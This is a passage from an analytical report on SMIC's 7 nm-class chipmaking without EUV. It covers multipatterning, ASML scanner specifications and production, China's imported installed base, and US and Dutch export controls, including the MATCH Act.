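5. The fab transfers the 64 nm pattern to a second sacrificial layer and repeats the coating and etching. The pitch is now 32 nm.
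6. A final etch cuts the pattern into the silicon to form the fins. Further masks remove the fins that the design does not need, along with the loops where spacers wrapped around the ends of mandrels.

The scanner prints nothing finer than 128 nm, which is easy for an immersion machine. The harder task is controlling the thickness of the spacer films, because the spacing of the finished lines depends on it. The thicknesses of the two sets of spacers have to add up to 32 nm. If they add up to 33 nm, the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines alternates between 33 and 31 nm. Such irregularities help analysts recognise the technique. STEEL Team and colleagues measured widths alternating between 21.5 and 24 nm on N+3's finest wires, which they consider consistent with SAQP.

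The 128 nm figure for the fins is inferred, because the mandrels are removed before the chip is finished. Considered alone, the fins in the processor cores would also fit mandrels spaced alternately 110 and 120 nm apart. The team prefers the regular 128 nm pattern because it also accounts for the fins in a memory block, and logic and memory should share one grid.

### Where the thresholds fall on N+3

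If the smallest pitch a single exposure can print is 76 to 80 nm, double patterning can reach 38 to 40 nm and quadruple patterning 19 to 20 nm. Many of N+3's layers have pitches at one of these limits.

| Layer on N+3 | Pitch (nm) | Least patterning needed | Pitch the scanner prints (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | about 32 | quadruple | 128 |
| Metal 0, wires inside cells | 32.5 | quadruple | 130 |
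| Metal 1 | 38 | double | 76 |
| Metal 2 | 40 | double | 80 |
| Metal 3 | 44 | double | 88 |
| Gates | 57 | double | 114 |
| Metals 4 to 6 | 80–82 | single | 80–82 |
| Metals 7 to 10 | 128 | single | 128 |

To make wires at a 32.5 nm pitch by double patterning, the scanner would have to print a pitch of 65 nm. That is below the theoretical minimum of 71.5 nm, so SMIC had to use quadruple patterning. Metal 1 and metal 2, at pitches of 38 and 40 nm, are only a few nanometres above the limit for double patterning. TSMC's N6 is less demanding, since none of its wiring needs quadruple patterning.

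This also explains why the hypothetical N+4 would be harder to make than its modest gain in density suggests. STEEL Team and colleagues expect metal 2 to shrink to about 35 nm, and metal 1 to 36 nm if SMIC keeps its current layout. Both layers would cross the boundary and probably need SAQP.

### What the extra steps cost

Litho-etch, litho-etch patterning takes up more scanner time because it exposes each layer more than once. Levenson, the editor of a lithography trade magazine, calculated that ASML's XT:1950i, which could expose 148 wafers an hour, would process only about 70 if each layer needed two exposures. SADP and SAQP need one exposure for the mandrels and more for the cuts, but deposition and etching machines do much of the added work. That suits China fairly well, because its toolmakers are much stronger in etching than in lithography.

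Overlay becomes a problem with cuts and with vias, the vertical connections between layers of wiring. A spacer lines itself up with its mandrel, but a cut depends on the scanner's aim to land on the right line and miss its neighbours. Errors also accumulate. *Optical lithography with and without NGL for single-digit nanometer nodes* describes a case in which a layer made with two exposures has to line up with one made with three, which in turn has to line up with another made with two. Some of the patterns then align with each other only through intermediate ones, and the overlay error can double. Printing one more layer in a single exposure does not solve this, because the layers beneath it still consist of several patterns. A fab with only a few EUV scanners would therefore still have much of the problem.

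Each added step can create defects. If every extra mask, with its etching and cleaning, ruined 0.5% of the dies (an illustrative figure), 34 extra masks would ruin 16% of them. TSMC tells customers that moving an existing N7 design to N6 keeps the die the same size and improves yield "because of a reduced number of masks and a simplified process".

Microscope images show that the trenches holding N+3's 32.5 nm wires narrow towards the bottom much more than the trenches in the layers above. A slight taper helps copper fill a trench, but STEEL Team and colleagues blame the tight pitch for how much these trenches narrow.

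### Masks per wafer, with and without EUV

The most useful comparison is a bar chart that TSMC showed at a conference in December 2019. It shows how many masks each process needs relative to TSMC's 16 nm process, and includes a hypothetical 5 nm process made without EUV. Each mask requires at least one pass through a scanner, so the chart also roughly compares the number of exposures. WikiChip's *TSMC Details 5 nm* measured the bars at 1.45 for 7 nm, 1.35 for 5 nm with EUV and 1.91 for 5 nm without it.

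Converting those ratios into mask counts requires assuming how many masks the 16 nm process uses. WikiChip and AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* both assume about 60. SemiWiki's lower estimates imply about 54.

| Estimate | 7 nm, no EUV | 5 nm with EUV | 5 nm without EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiChip | 87 | 81 | 115 |
| AnandTech | 90–95 | 75–80 | more than 110 |
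| SemiWiki | 78 | 70 | – |

All three sources describe the same TSMC presentation, so their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm the figures. The ratios are more reliable than the counts. By WikiChip's measurements, a 5 nm process without EUV needs 41% more masks than one with EUV, and 32% more than TSMC's 7 nm process.

TSMC reported in its paper that more than ten EUV layers each replaced at least four immersion layers, though SemiWiki reports that the speaker lowered this to more than three. WikiChip reports a saving of 34 masks, which is possible at either ratio, with about 11 EUV layers at four to one or 17 at three to one. Elsewhere, WikiChip states that 11 to 13 EUV masks replaced about 35 immersion layers. That would save only 22 to 24 masks, so 35 is probably the net number of masks saved, not the number of layers replaced.

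EUV saves scanner time even though the machines are slower. Four immersion exposures at 295 wafers an hour take 49 seconds per wafer, while one EUV exposure at 220 wafers an hour takes 16 seconds. The comparison leaves out the etching and deposition that go with the three extra exposures.

SMIC does not publish mask counts, but TSMC's ratios give a rough idea of how a Chinese 5 nm-class process would affect output. N+4 would be 22% denser than N+3. If it also needed 32% more exposures, the same scanners would process 24% fewer wafers and print about 8% fewer transistors. The real increase in exposures is probably smaller, because N+3 already uses quadruple patterning, which TSMC's 7 nm process did not. SMIC might therefore print about as many transistors as before, though they would be better ones. Where scanners limit output, a forecast that China will gain 22% more computing hardware by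 reaching "5 nm" is probably too high.

### Does the lack of EUV rule out nodes below 7 nm?

A single immersion exposure can print pitches down to about 76 nm, and newer nodes need much tighter ones. SemiWiki puts the finest metal pitch of TSMC's 5 nm process at 28 nm, and WikiChip puts it at 30 nm. TrendForce calls EUV "a critical requirement for process nodes below 7 nm", and many people take this to mean that a country without EUV cannot go below 7 nm.

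Those premises would also rule out making 7 nm chips without EUV. A 7 nm process has metal pitches of about 40 nm, far below what one immersion exposure can print, yet TSMC's first one, N7, went into full volume production without EUV, as Cadence (2020), a maker of chip-design software, notes. To put the limit at 7 nm, the argument must also assume that multipatterning can't print finer pitches than a 7 nm process needs, but quadruple patterning reaches 19 to 20 nm, well below 28 nm.

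The physical objection to working without EUV is stronger for cuts, contacts and vias. Spacers make long parallel lines, not isolated holes, so a fab without EUV has to divide dense holes among several masks and align them precisely. An engineer quoted by SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, expected EUV to be used mainly for these layers at 7 nm, with metal layers following at 5 nm. Even so, TSMC's chart showed a 5 nm process without EUV as possible, but with a large number of masks.

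Intel's 10 nm process, which is comparable to the foundries' 7 nm ones, is a less comfortable precedent than N7. Intel reached a gate pitch of about 54 nm without EUV, but high-volume production came roughly three years later than planned, and the company's management blamed multipatterning for part of the delay. N+3 then showed that SMIC could match the density of N6, a process that does use EUV, with immersion scanners alone. (EUV would not have helped much with every dimension. Even chipmakers that have it have found 48 nm to be the practical limit for gate pitch, according to STEEL Team and colleagues.)

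All three processes are 7 nm-class, so they show that 7 nm doesn't need EUV. But nobody is known to run a 5 nm-class process in volume without it. The case against a Chinese 5 nm process therefore has to be economic. TrendForce makes this case, saying that the cost and yield problems of DUV multipatterning become increasingly hard to sustain below 7 nm.

TSMC could choose between 81 masks with EUV and 115 without it. Its customers could have gone to Samsung if its prices had risen too far, so it had a strong reason to buy EUV scanners. SMIC doesn't have that choice, but Huawei cannot order from TSMC, and the Chinese government is willing to spend heavily on domestic chips. A process that would have been a poor commercial choice for TSMC may therefore still be worth running in China.

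Public money does not make defective dies work, and SMIC cannot use the same wafers for both a poor process and N+3. Forecasts should account for missing EUV by giving a Chinese 5 nm process a late date, a low yield and more exposures per wafer. A zero probability is hard to defend, and high output in the first few years would be nearly as hard to justify.

### Why the type of scanner is not enough

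ASML's leading immersion scanners since 2008 all share a wavelength, an NA and a rated half-pitch of 38 nm, so the resolution formula gives the same result for each. They differ greatly in throughput and overlay, which matter most for multipatterning.

ASML gives two figures for overlay. The single-machine figure is for layers printed by the same scanner, usually with the wafer on the same table. The matched-machine figure is for layers printed by different scanners, and it is always worse. A busy fab sends wafers to whichever machine is free, so the matched-machine figure is often the one that matters.

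| Immersion model | Wafers per hour | Single-machine overlay (nm) | Matched overlay (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XT:1950i | 148 | 3.5 | – |
| NXT:1950i | 175–200 | 2.5–3 | – |
| NXT:1980Di | 275 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| NXT:2000i | 275 | 1.4 | – |
| NXT:2050i | 295 | 1.0 | – |
| NXT:2100i | – | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| NXT:1980Fi | 330 | – | 2.5 |

The range for the NXT:1950i comes from two sources. ASML (2008) announced a design speed of more than 200 wafers an hour and an overlay of 2.5 nm, while Raaijmakers (2021), looking back, gives 175 wafers an hour and 3 nm. The overlay figures for the NXT:1980Di also differ. ASML (2015) reported a demonstrated overlay of 1.2 nm at launch, which is better than the 1.6 nm it now specifies.

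ASML's current flagship immersion scanner is the NXT:2150i. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i* claims 5% more throughput than the NXT:2100i and 15% better overlay on customers' wafers. The fastest immersion model is the NXT:1980Fi, which ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* describes as a tool for "mid-critical" layers, those just above the most sensitive ones. Its matched overlay error is almost twice that of the NXT:2100i. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* attributes 330 wafers an hour and 2.5 nm overlay to ASML's "current flagship immersion tools", but those are the figures for the NXT:1980Fi. Using them as the standard for a Chinese scanner would overstate the flagship's speed and understate its accuracy.

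An old rule of thumb relates overlay to the pitch a tool can print when two exposures share a layer. Misalignment between the exposures changes the width of the features, and Levenson reported that a 10% tolerance on 32 nm features required overlay below 3.2 nm. By the same rule, an overlay of 2.5 nm is good enough for a pitch of 50 nm, 1.6 nm for a pitch of 32 nm, and 0.9 nm for a pitch of 18 nm. The NXT:1980Di would then be just about adequate for the finest layers of N+3 and the NXT:1950i would not, although the resolution formula gives the same result for both. The rule is crude because it ignores the help from spacers and the errors that build up across layers, and this comparison uses the more favorable single-machine figures.

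Press reports liken China's domestic immersion scanner to the NXT:1950i, which ASML marketed for double patterning in 32 nm and 22 nm processes. Nobody has published the Chinese machine's overlay or throughput. A scanner comparable to the NXT:1950i could print the 128 nm mandrels for N+3's fins without trouble but still place the cuts too inaccurately for a decent yield.

TrendForce points out that scanners from different manufacturers are calibrated differently, so patterns shift when a wafer moves between them. In a fab that mainly uses ASML machines, a Chinese scanner may therefore work best, at least at first, on layers that can tolerate shifts of a few nanometres.

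Scanners differ in throughput, so equal numbers of them can represent different capacity. A scanner's "wafers per hour" counts exposure passes, so a wafer that needs 40 immersion exposures counts 40 times. ASML expected the NXT:1950i to handle well over 4,000 passes a day and says its latest machines can exceed 6,000. At 40 exposures per wafer, the older machine could do all the immersion work for about 100 wafers a day and the newer one for about 150. Ten of the newer machines can therefore do as much of this work as about fifteen of the older ones, before accounting for overlay. A model name can also understate what a scanner can do, because ASML sells upgrade packages that bring older NXT scanners up to newer standards.

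EUV machines vary just as much in throughput. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, the low-NA NXE:3800E exposes 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than its predecessor, the NXE:3600D, though ASML's chief executive gives 230 in the same document. The high-NA EXE:5200B exposes 175. The figures for the NXE:3800E and EXE:5200B are not directly comparable, because ASML quotes the first at a light dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre and the second at 50. A higher dose gives smoother lines but takes longer, and each chipmaker chooses its own. In 2019 SemiWiki reported hearing that TSMC used a much lower dose than Samsung and got more than twice the throughput from its EUV scanners.

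## How many lithography tools ASML makes a year

In 2025 ASML sold 48 EUV scanners and about 131 immersion DUV scanners. It has almost no rivals in either type, so that is nearly all of the world's supply, excluding machines from Chinese toolmakers. Some of ASML's DUV machines go to Chinese fabs, so frontier chipmakers don't receive all of its output.

"Tools per year" should mean the number of new scanners of one type that a manufacturer finishes and delivers in a calendar year. Toolmakers seldom publish exactly that number. They publish shipments, sales, capacity or revenue instead, and press reports often use these figures interchangeably.

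### Shipments, sales and capacity

A toolmaker counts a scanner as shipped when it leaves the factory, but records the sale only when accounting rules allow it to recognise the revenue. That can be months later if the customer first has to install and test the machine.

The difference between machines supplied and machines recognised as sales is largest for high-NA EUV. *Financial performance*, a chapter of ASML's 2025 annual report, lists six high-NA machines recognised as sales, two in 2024 and four in 2025. *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*, a Tom's Hardware article on the 2025 results, says ASML had supplied at least eight to customers, which is at least a third more. The choice of measure matters much less for low-NA and immersion machines, because ASML sells dozens of them a year. The Tom's Hardware article also says ASML "shipped" 48 EUV systems in 2025. That is ASML's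 figure for systems recognised as sales, but the error matters little.

A company may make far fewer machines in a year than it has the capacity to make. In 2023 ASML was aiming for a worldwide capacity of 600 DUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* (2023). It sold 279 in 2025, so either ASML never built all that capacity or some of it stood idle. Using the target as an estimate of 2025 output would have overstated it by more than a factor of two.

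ASML expects to ship about as many machines as it can make in 2026, because customers want all of them. In its July results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 low-NA EUV and 130 immersion machines. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, gave analysts the same numbers for expected shipments, according to the transcript in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

A single quarter's sales are a poor guide to ASML's yearly output. ASML sold 67 new lithography machines in the first quarter of 2026, 86 in the second and 113 in the third. Multiplying by four would give 268 a year from the first quarter and 452 from the third.

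### Output in 2024 and 2025

| Systems recognised as sales | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-NA EUV | 2 | 4 |
| Low-NA EUV | 42 | 44 |
| Immersion DUV | 129 | 131 |
| Dry DUV | 245 | 148 |
| **All lithography** | **418** | **327** |
| of which used machines | 38 | 27 |

The EUV figures and the totals are from ASML. Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)* divides the 2024 total by type of machine, and its numbers add up to ASML's 418. The immersion figure for 2025 is from Tom's Hardware and fits Dassen's remark that 130 immersion shipments in 2026 would be similar to 2025. The dry machines are the remainder.

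ASML's sales of DUV machines, the older technology, fell by a quarter in 2025, from 374 to 279. Dry machines, which print a chip's coarser layers, account for the whole decline. Their sales fell by 40%, while immersion sales rose by two, to 131. The immersion figure is the right one for comparing ASML with a Chinese maker of immersion scanners, because using the DUV total would more than double ASML's output and show a decline that did not occur in immersion sales.

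The combined number of EUV and DUV machines is even less informative. ASML sold 22% fewer lithography machines in 2025 than in 2024, but its revenue from new and used systems rose by 12%. Revenue that year averaged about €242 million per EUV machine and €43 million per DUV machine, so selling a few more EUV machines more than made up for selling many fewer DUV machines.

The total for 2026 will probably be just as unhelpful. ASML sold 266 new lithography machines in the first nine months. If fourth-quarter sales only match the third quarter's, the total for the year will be about 380, the same number ASML (2026) reports for 2024. But the 2026 total will include around 65 low-NA EUV machines, up from 42 in 2024, and ASML expects total revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion, up from €28 billion.

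ASML buys back or takes in older scanners, refurbishes them and sells them to new owners. A used scanner adds capacity to the fab that buys it but doesn't increase the number of scanners in the world. If all 27 used machines in 2025 were DUV models, which seems likely, ASML made 252 new DUV machines that year, not 279. A few of the 131 immersion machines may also be used. The correction is small for ASML, but used machines should be counted only when measuring how many scanners a country acquires, not how many a toolmaker can produce.

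### Totals of 327, 535 and 600

ASML's *2025 Annual Report* web page lists 535 "system sales in units" among the year's highlights, while the chapter on financial performance gives 327. According to a footnote, the lower figure excludes metrology and inspection systems, which measure printed patterns and look for defects but do not print anything.

The difference is 208 metrology and inspection machines, which are cheap by ASML's standards. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts their sales at €825 million for the year, or about €4 million each, less than a tenth of the average for a DUV scanner. Counting all 535 machines as scanners would overstate ASML's scanner output by 64%, and counting them all as immersion machines would give a figure four times too high.

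ASML told Tom's Hardware that 600 DUV machines was its worldwide target for yearly capacity, and that reports applying the figure to China were based on a mistranslation. Those English-language reports cited a 2023 interview that ASML's China manager, Shen Bo, gave to a Chinese outlet. They said he predicted that ASML would have 600 DUV machines installed in China by the end of 2025.

The mistake treated ASML's production rate as the number of its machines in China. Shen said in the same interview that China already had around 1,400 ASML machines, so the mistaken figure implied that China's fleet would shrink by more than half in two years. That discrepancy could have revealed the mistake, but the 1,400 included metrology machines, and Tom's Hardware could only presume that fewer than 600 of them were scanners. The headline still gives the wrong number, followed by "(Updated)".

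### Plans for 2027 and 2028

In July 2026 ASML said it planned to add 30% to its capacity for both low-NA EUV and immersion machines in 2027. It was also investigating "another 30%" for 2028.

| Year | Low-NA EUV | Immersion DUV | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | 131 | sales |
| 2026 | about 65 | about 130 | capacity and expected shipments |
| 2027 | about 85 | about 170 | planned capacity |
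| 2028, if the second 30% is a share of 2026 capacity | about 104 | about 208 | under study in July |
| 2028, if it is a share of 2027 capacity | about 110 | about 220 | under study in July |

ASML's wording allows both readings for 2028. The company defined the first increase as 30% of 2026 capacity, and "another 30%" could mean the same amount again. The compound reading is more likely, because an analyst from the bank UBS said on the July call that the increase implied 110 EUV tools in 2028, and ASML's executives answered his question without correcting the number. The two readings differ by only 6 EUV machines and 12 immersion machines, which matters far less than whether ASML carries out the expansion.

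The figure of 65 covers low-NA machines only. The 2025 total of 48 EUV machines included four high-NA machines, so the like-for-like increase in 2026 is from 44 to 65, or 48%. Comparing 65 with the full 48 would give only 35%. ASML gave no high-NA capacity figure in its July results, and its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts only that the company would match supply to demand. ASML expects high-NA machines to start supporting high-volume production in 2027.

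ASML's immersion output stayed at about 130 machines a year from 2024 to 2026, so the 30% increase planned for 2027 would be the first significant growth in three years. Dassen said ASML had worked with its suppliers in 2026 to "re-accelerate" immersion output, which suggests that production slowed and then recovered even though the annual total stayed about the same.

On the July call, Dassen described 85 EUV machines in 2027 as a balance between what customers wanted and what ASML and its suppliers could deliver. By October, Fouquet expected planned supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML was looking for ways to raise 2028 capacity by more than the 30% it had been studying, and some customers had asked about placing orders for 2029 and 2030.

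Planned capacity is a reasonable forecast of output for 2027, since ASML should be able to sell whatever it finishes. In July, it already had orders for nearly all of its 2027 low-NA machines. Fouquet also said that both 30% increases would fit into the company's existing clean rooms, so the expansion does not require new buildings. It does depend on ASML's suppliers, and a shortage at one of them could delay it.

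The 2028 figures are less certain and could be too low or too high. In January, ASML expected 2026 revenue of €34 billion to €39 billion, but by October the bottom of its forecast range was €5 billion above the top of the January range. A continued boom in AI spending could push 2028 capacity well past 110 EUV machines. But ASML also set its 2023 target of 600 DUV machines when demand exceeded supply, and two years later it sold fewer than 300.

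### More wafers from each machine

A 30% increase in EUV machines will add more than 30% to the wafer capacity that ASML ships. On the July call, Dassen said ASML will add about 45% more capacity in 2027 than in 2026 because it will sell a faster mix of machines.

The capacity added in a year is the number of machines multiplied by the wafers each can expose. If the number of machines rises by 30% and the capacity added rises by 45%, the average machine must be about 12% more productive (1.45 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.12).

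That is plausible, because the NXE:3800E is 37% faster than the NXE:3600D. If a little over a third of the low-NA machines shipped in 2026 were the older model, and all those shipped in 2027 were the newer one, the average would rise by 12%. The actual mix is uncertain, because Benzinga's transcript garbles the model names in Dassen's answer. ASML is also developing the NXE:3800F, which may account for some of the gain.

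Low-NA sales were 44 machines in 2025 and should be about 85 in 2027, a rise of 93%. If the average machine in 2026 is at least as fast as in 2025, the EUV wafer capacity that ASML ships will grow by at least 114% over the same period. Dassen's 45% applies to EUV and not to the 30% increase in immersion machines, although newer immersion models are faster too.

Revenue in 2025 suggests the same effect. ASML sold only two more low-NA machines than in 2024, but they brought in €2.6 billion more, and ASML attributes part of its higher profit margin to a more favourable mix of models. Revenue is a rough proxy at best because, as Dassen said in July, ASML sets prices by the value of a machine to its customers and can charge more when chips are scarce.

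The 45% compares the EUV capacity added in 2027 with the capacity added in 2026, and does not measure growth in the world's total EUV capacity. Suppose, for illustration, that chipmakers had 300 EUV machines at the start of 2026, all as productive as the ones ASML shipped that year. They would end 2026 with 365. The 2027 shipments would add the equivalent of 94 more such machines, so total capacity would grow by 26%. Retiring old machines would reduce this growth only slightly, because about 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use.

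ASML's upgrade packages for installed scanners add capacity without increasing its unit sales. If a package made 100 installed scanners 10% faster, their owners would gain as much capacity as from 10 new ones. Dassen's 45% does not include the upgrades, which he described as a further gain.

In 2025 ASML made many such upgrades to NXE:3800E machines that it had delivered before they reached full speed. ASML reports that this moved a substantial part of its EUV system revenue into the category for work on installed machines, so dividing the remaining EUV system revenue by the number of machines understates what customers paid for them.

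No published figure shows how much wafer capacity the upgrades add each year. The closest available measure is ASML's revenue from installed machines, which rose from just under €2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes all €3.3 billion as upgrade sales, but the total also includes routine service. ASML attributes the unexpectedly high figure to demand for productivity upgrades, so upgrade sales are probably growing faster than the category as a whole.

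## The imported tools already in China's fabs

China makes almost no advanced scanners, yet SMIC has shipped 7 nm-class chips since 2022, because it bought its scanners from ASML. How many wafers a country can print depends on its installed base, the scanners already in its fabs. A year's production only changes that base at the margin:

installed base next year = installed base now − retirements + imports + domestic output

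SMIC also needed people who knew how to use its scanners. AI Futures Project credits much of SMIC's rise to its chief executive, Liang Mong Song, and the engineers he brought after leaving TSMC and Samsung.

### How many immersion scanners China has

AI Futures Project estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. This figure probably covers only immersion scanners, or some other subset of the more advanced models, because it is too small to include dry scanners as well. At the 2025 average of €43 million per DUV machine, 180 machines would cost €7.7 billion for all four years. Chinese customers paid ASML about €10 billion in 2024 alone, though some of that went on servicing and measuring equipment. If all 180 were immersion scanners, China imported 45 a year, a believable share at about a third of the roughly 130 that ASML now sells annually.

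Shen Bo's 2023 count of 1,400 ASML machines in China cannot replace this estimate, because the count included dry scanners and metrology machines.

Today's base also includes machines that China bought before 2021 and after 2024. If imports continued at 45 a year, China would have acquired about 270 machines between 2021 and the end of 2026. The real total is probably higher, because this count excludes purchases before 2021 and ASML's revenue from China has stayed close to its 2024 level. The estimate is rough, so any forecast that would change much if the base were 350 is uncertain.

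Some of these scanners are in fabs that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own in China, since machines delivered to those fabs count as Chinese imports. Chinese memory makers and foundries that make 28 nm chips also use immersion scanners, so SMIC's 7 nm-class lines have only a fraction of the total.

AI Futures Project reports that China imported the NXT:1980Di in large numbers and holds a significant fleet of more advanced machines bought before the current restrictions, but it does not divide its count by model. The two groups differ mainly in overlay, and the NXT:1980Di's is probably only just adequate for the finest layers of N+3. A fab that owned both would sensibly keep the more advanced machines for the layers that tolerate the least error. Output at 7 nm could then depend on a small number of scanners that China can no longer buy, even if the total fleet is large.

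### China's share of ASML's sales

| Year | China's share of ASML's revenue | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 36% | €10 billion |
| 2025 | nearly a third | €10 billion |
| 2026 | about a fifth | €9 billion |

All three are shares of value. The first comes from ASML's accounts for 2024. The second is a POLITICO figure cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The third comes from IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The period isn't stated there, but it is probably 2026, because the share in 2025 was much higher. The value for 2026 is that share multiplied by ASML's own revenue forecast.

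China's share of ASML's sales fell by almost half in two years, but Chinese customers' spending fell by little more than a tenth. The share fell mostly because ASML's sales grew elsewhere, so the drop is poor evidence that Chinese fabs have stopped buying.

China's share of the scanners ASML sells must be higher than its share of ASML's scanner revenue, because it buys no EUV machines, which cost more than five times as much as the average DUV machine. ASML sold about €23.6 billion of scanners in 2025. If Chinese customers accounted for a third of that and paid the average DUV price, they bought more than half of the 327 machines sold. The real number is probably lower, since Chinese fabs buy many immersion scanners, which cost more than dry ones. Even so, multiplying ASML's total output by China's share of revenue would give a number that is far too low.

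### Export controls from 2019 to 2024

In 2019 the United States pushed the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and none has entered the country since.

Limits on DUV came later. In October 2022, new US rules barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, which removed some of the people who serviced machines there. In 2023, the Netherlands began to require licences for immersion scanners with a single-machine overlay of 1.5 nm or better. This covered ASML's NXT:2000i, at 1.4 nm, but not the neighbouring model, the NXT:1980Di, at 1.6 nm. The restricted machines were the best immersion scanners ASML made. Stanciuc describes them as older, which is true only in comparison with EUV.

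The United States then extended its own limits to scanners with an overlay of up to 2.4 nm. These limits covered the NXT:1980Di, but only for sales to fabs that made advanced chips. The Dutch government took over the licensing of these machines in September 2024. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States has not substantively updated its controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024.

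Under the one exception to these rules, a Chinese fab that makes only older kinds of chip can still import the NXT:1980Di, although the same machine can make 7 nm chips with multipatterning. SMIC cannot, because the controls cut it off from new ASML immersion machines, according to AI Futures Project. The arrangement works only if officials know what each fab is making and the fab doesn't later switch to more advanced chips.

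### Where China makes 7 nm-class chips

The only firm evidence is about SMIC, whose chips analysts have cut open. STEEL Team and colleagues count N+3 as SMIC's third 7 nm-class process, after N+1 in 2022 and N+2 in 2023. SMIC has also been trying to make 5 nm chips on its imported scanners, but AI Futures Project believes the company has not yet reached a viable yield.

SMIC has reportedly licensed its processes to HLMC, a foundry in the Hua Hong group. If so, HLMC could skip much of SMIC's trial and error, but it would still need enough immersion scanners of its own. As a foundry known for older processes, HLMC was the kind of customer that could still buy the NXT:1980Di. If HLMC has both the licence and the scanners, counting only SMIC's machines would understate how many scanners China can use for 7 nm-class production.

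A reported licence is much weaker evidence of production than a chip examined under a microscope, and a fab can hold a licence for years before it gets a decent yield. Similarly, SemiAnalysis says Huawei is building its own fabs, but that does not establish that they make 7 nm-class chips in volume.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both houses of the US Congress introduced versions of a bill that would stop Chinese-owned fabs from obtaining the NXT:1980Di scanner. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would replace controls on particular buyers with countrywide ones that cover every Chinese-owned fab. Foreign companies could still equip the fabs they already own in China.

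As soon as the bill became law, US agencies would start asking allied governments to adopt matching rules, and within three months they would identify the equipment and the fabs to restrict. If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would apply its own rules to that country's machines. It could claim authority over any machine with even the slightest American content. ASML's scanners have plenty, including light sources from Cymer, a Californian company ASML bought in 2013.

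Michael Baumgartner, the bill's House sponsor, later offered a softer text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*.

| | Bill as introduced | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
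| Licences for new machines | policy of denial | presumption of denial |
| Immersion scanners | all, regardless of overlay | defined through a US control list |
| Servicing at restricted fabs | licence required, policy of denial | licence required |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | named | not named |
| Expiry | after five years | after five years |

The substitute probably still covers every immersion scanner, because it cites an entry in the US control list but removes one of that entry's parameters, apparently the overlay threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* also reports that the immersion limits survived revision in full. But the revised bill it describes kept the 150-day deadline and all five named Chinese firms, which doesn't match the substitute. In November, Stanciuc still gave the deadline as 150 days, citing the Senate sponsors, so it is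 worth checking which text a given deadline comes from.

The substitute is least clear on servicing. Its operative clause requires a licence but does not require officials to refuse one. Under a later clause, officials are to certify each year that they review servicing applications under "the same standard" as sales, which is a presumption of denial. How the Commerce Department resolved this would determine whether ASML's engineers could keep working at SMIC.

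The two texts would also treat HLMC differently. The bill as introduced covers Hua Hong by name, along with any company that has a technology transfer agreement with SMIC. The substitute drops both provisions, so HLMC would face the restrictions on individual fabs only if US agencies found that it made advanced chips. The countrywide controls would still prevent it from buying new immersion scanners.

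Both texts acknowledge that China may stockpile equipment before the rules take effect. The substitute allows up to 300 days in total before then. At 45 immersion scanners a year, China would import another 37 in that time, and Chinese fabs would have a strong reason to order faster. ASML's order book is full, however, and that might limit their purchases more than the law would.

By early December 2026 neither house had passed the Act. IO+ reports that it is now tied to the annual US defence bill, which Congress aims to approve by the end of the year. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, considers the proposal too broad and says it may be delayed until 2027 if Congress can't amend it in time. He still expects enough political support for further limits on exports of advanced chip technology to China.

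The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond US borders. In November its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners". The cabinet then decided to write to Congress, as the lower house of parliament had already done, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington. Dutch ministers want to decide for themselves what Dutch companies may export, and they could do so while keeping their existing restrictions.

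### Imports against domestic output

While imports continue, yearly domestic output seems the wrong thing to count. Suppose China has 270 immersion scanners, imports 45 a year and makes ten (the ten is invented). Imports would add 17% a year to the installed base and domestic machines 4%, and the domestic machines would probably be worse. A forecaster who counted only Chinese-made scanners would miss the 270 machines already installed and most of the growth.

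Imports also hold down China's own output of tools. AI Futures Project argues that an ASML machine is overwhelmingly the best economic choice wherever a Chinese fab can get one, since it gives better yields and throughput. Chinese toolmakers therefore get few orders and few chances to find and fix their machines' faults on real wafers. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, makes a related argument against the MATCH Act, saying that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in opposing the bill, which would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). But Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools did see very high sales after earlier controls, so he may well be right that limits would speed up Chinese toolmaking. The number of scanners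 China builds while it can still import them is therefore a poor guide to how many it would build after a ban.

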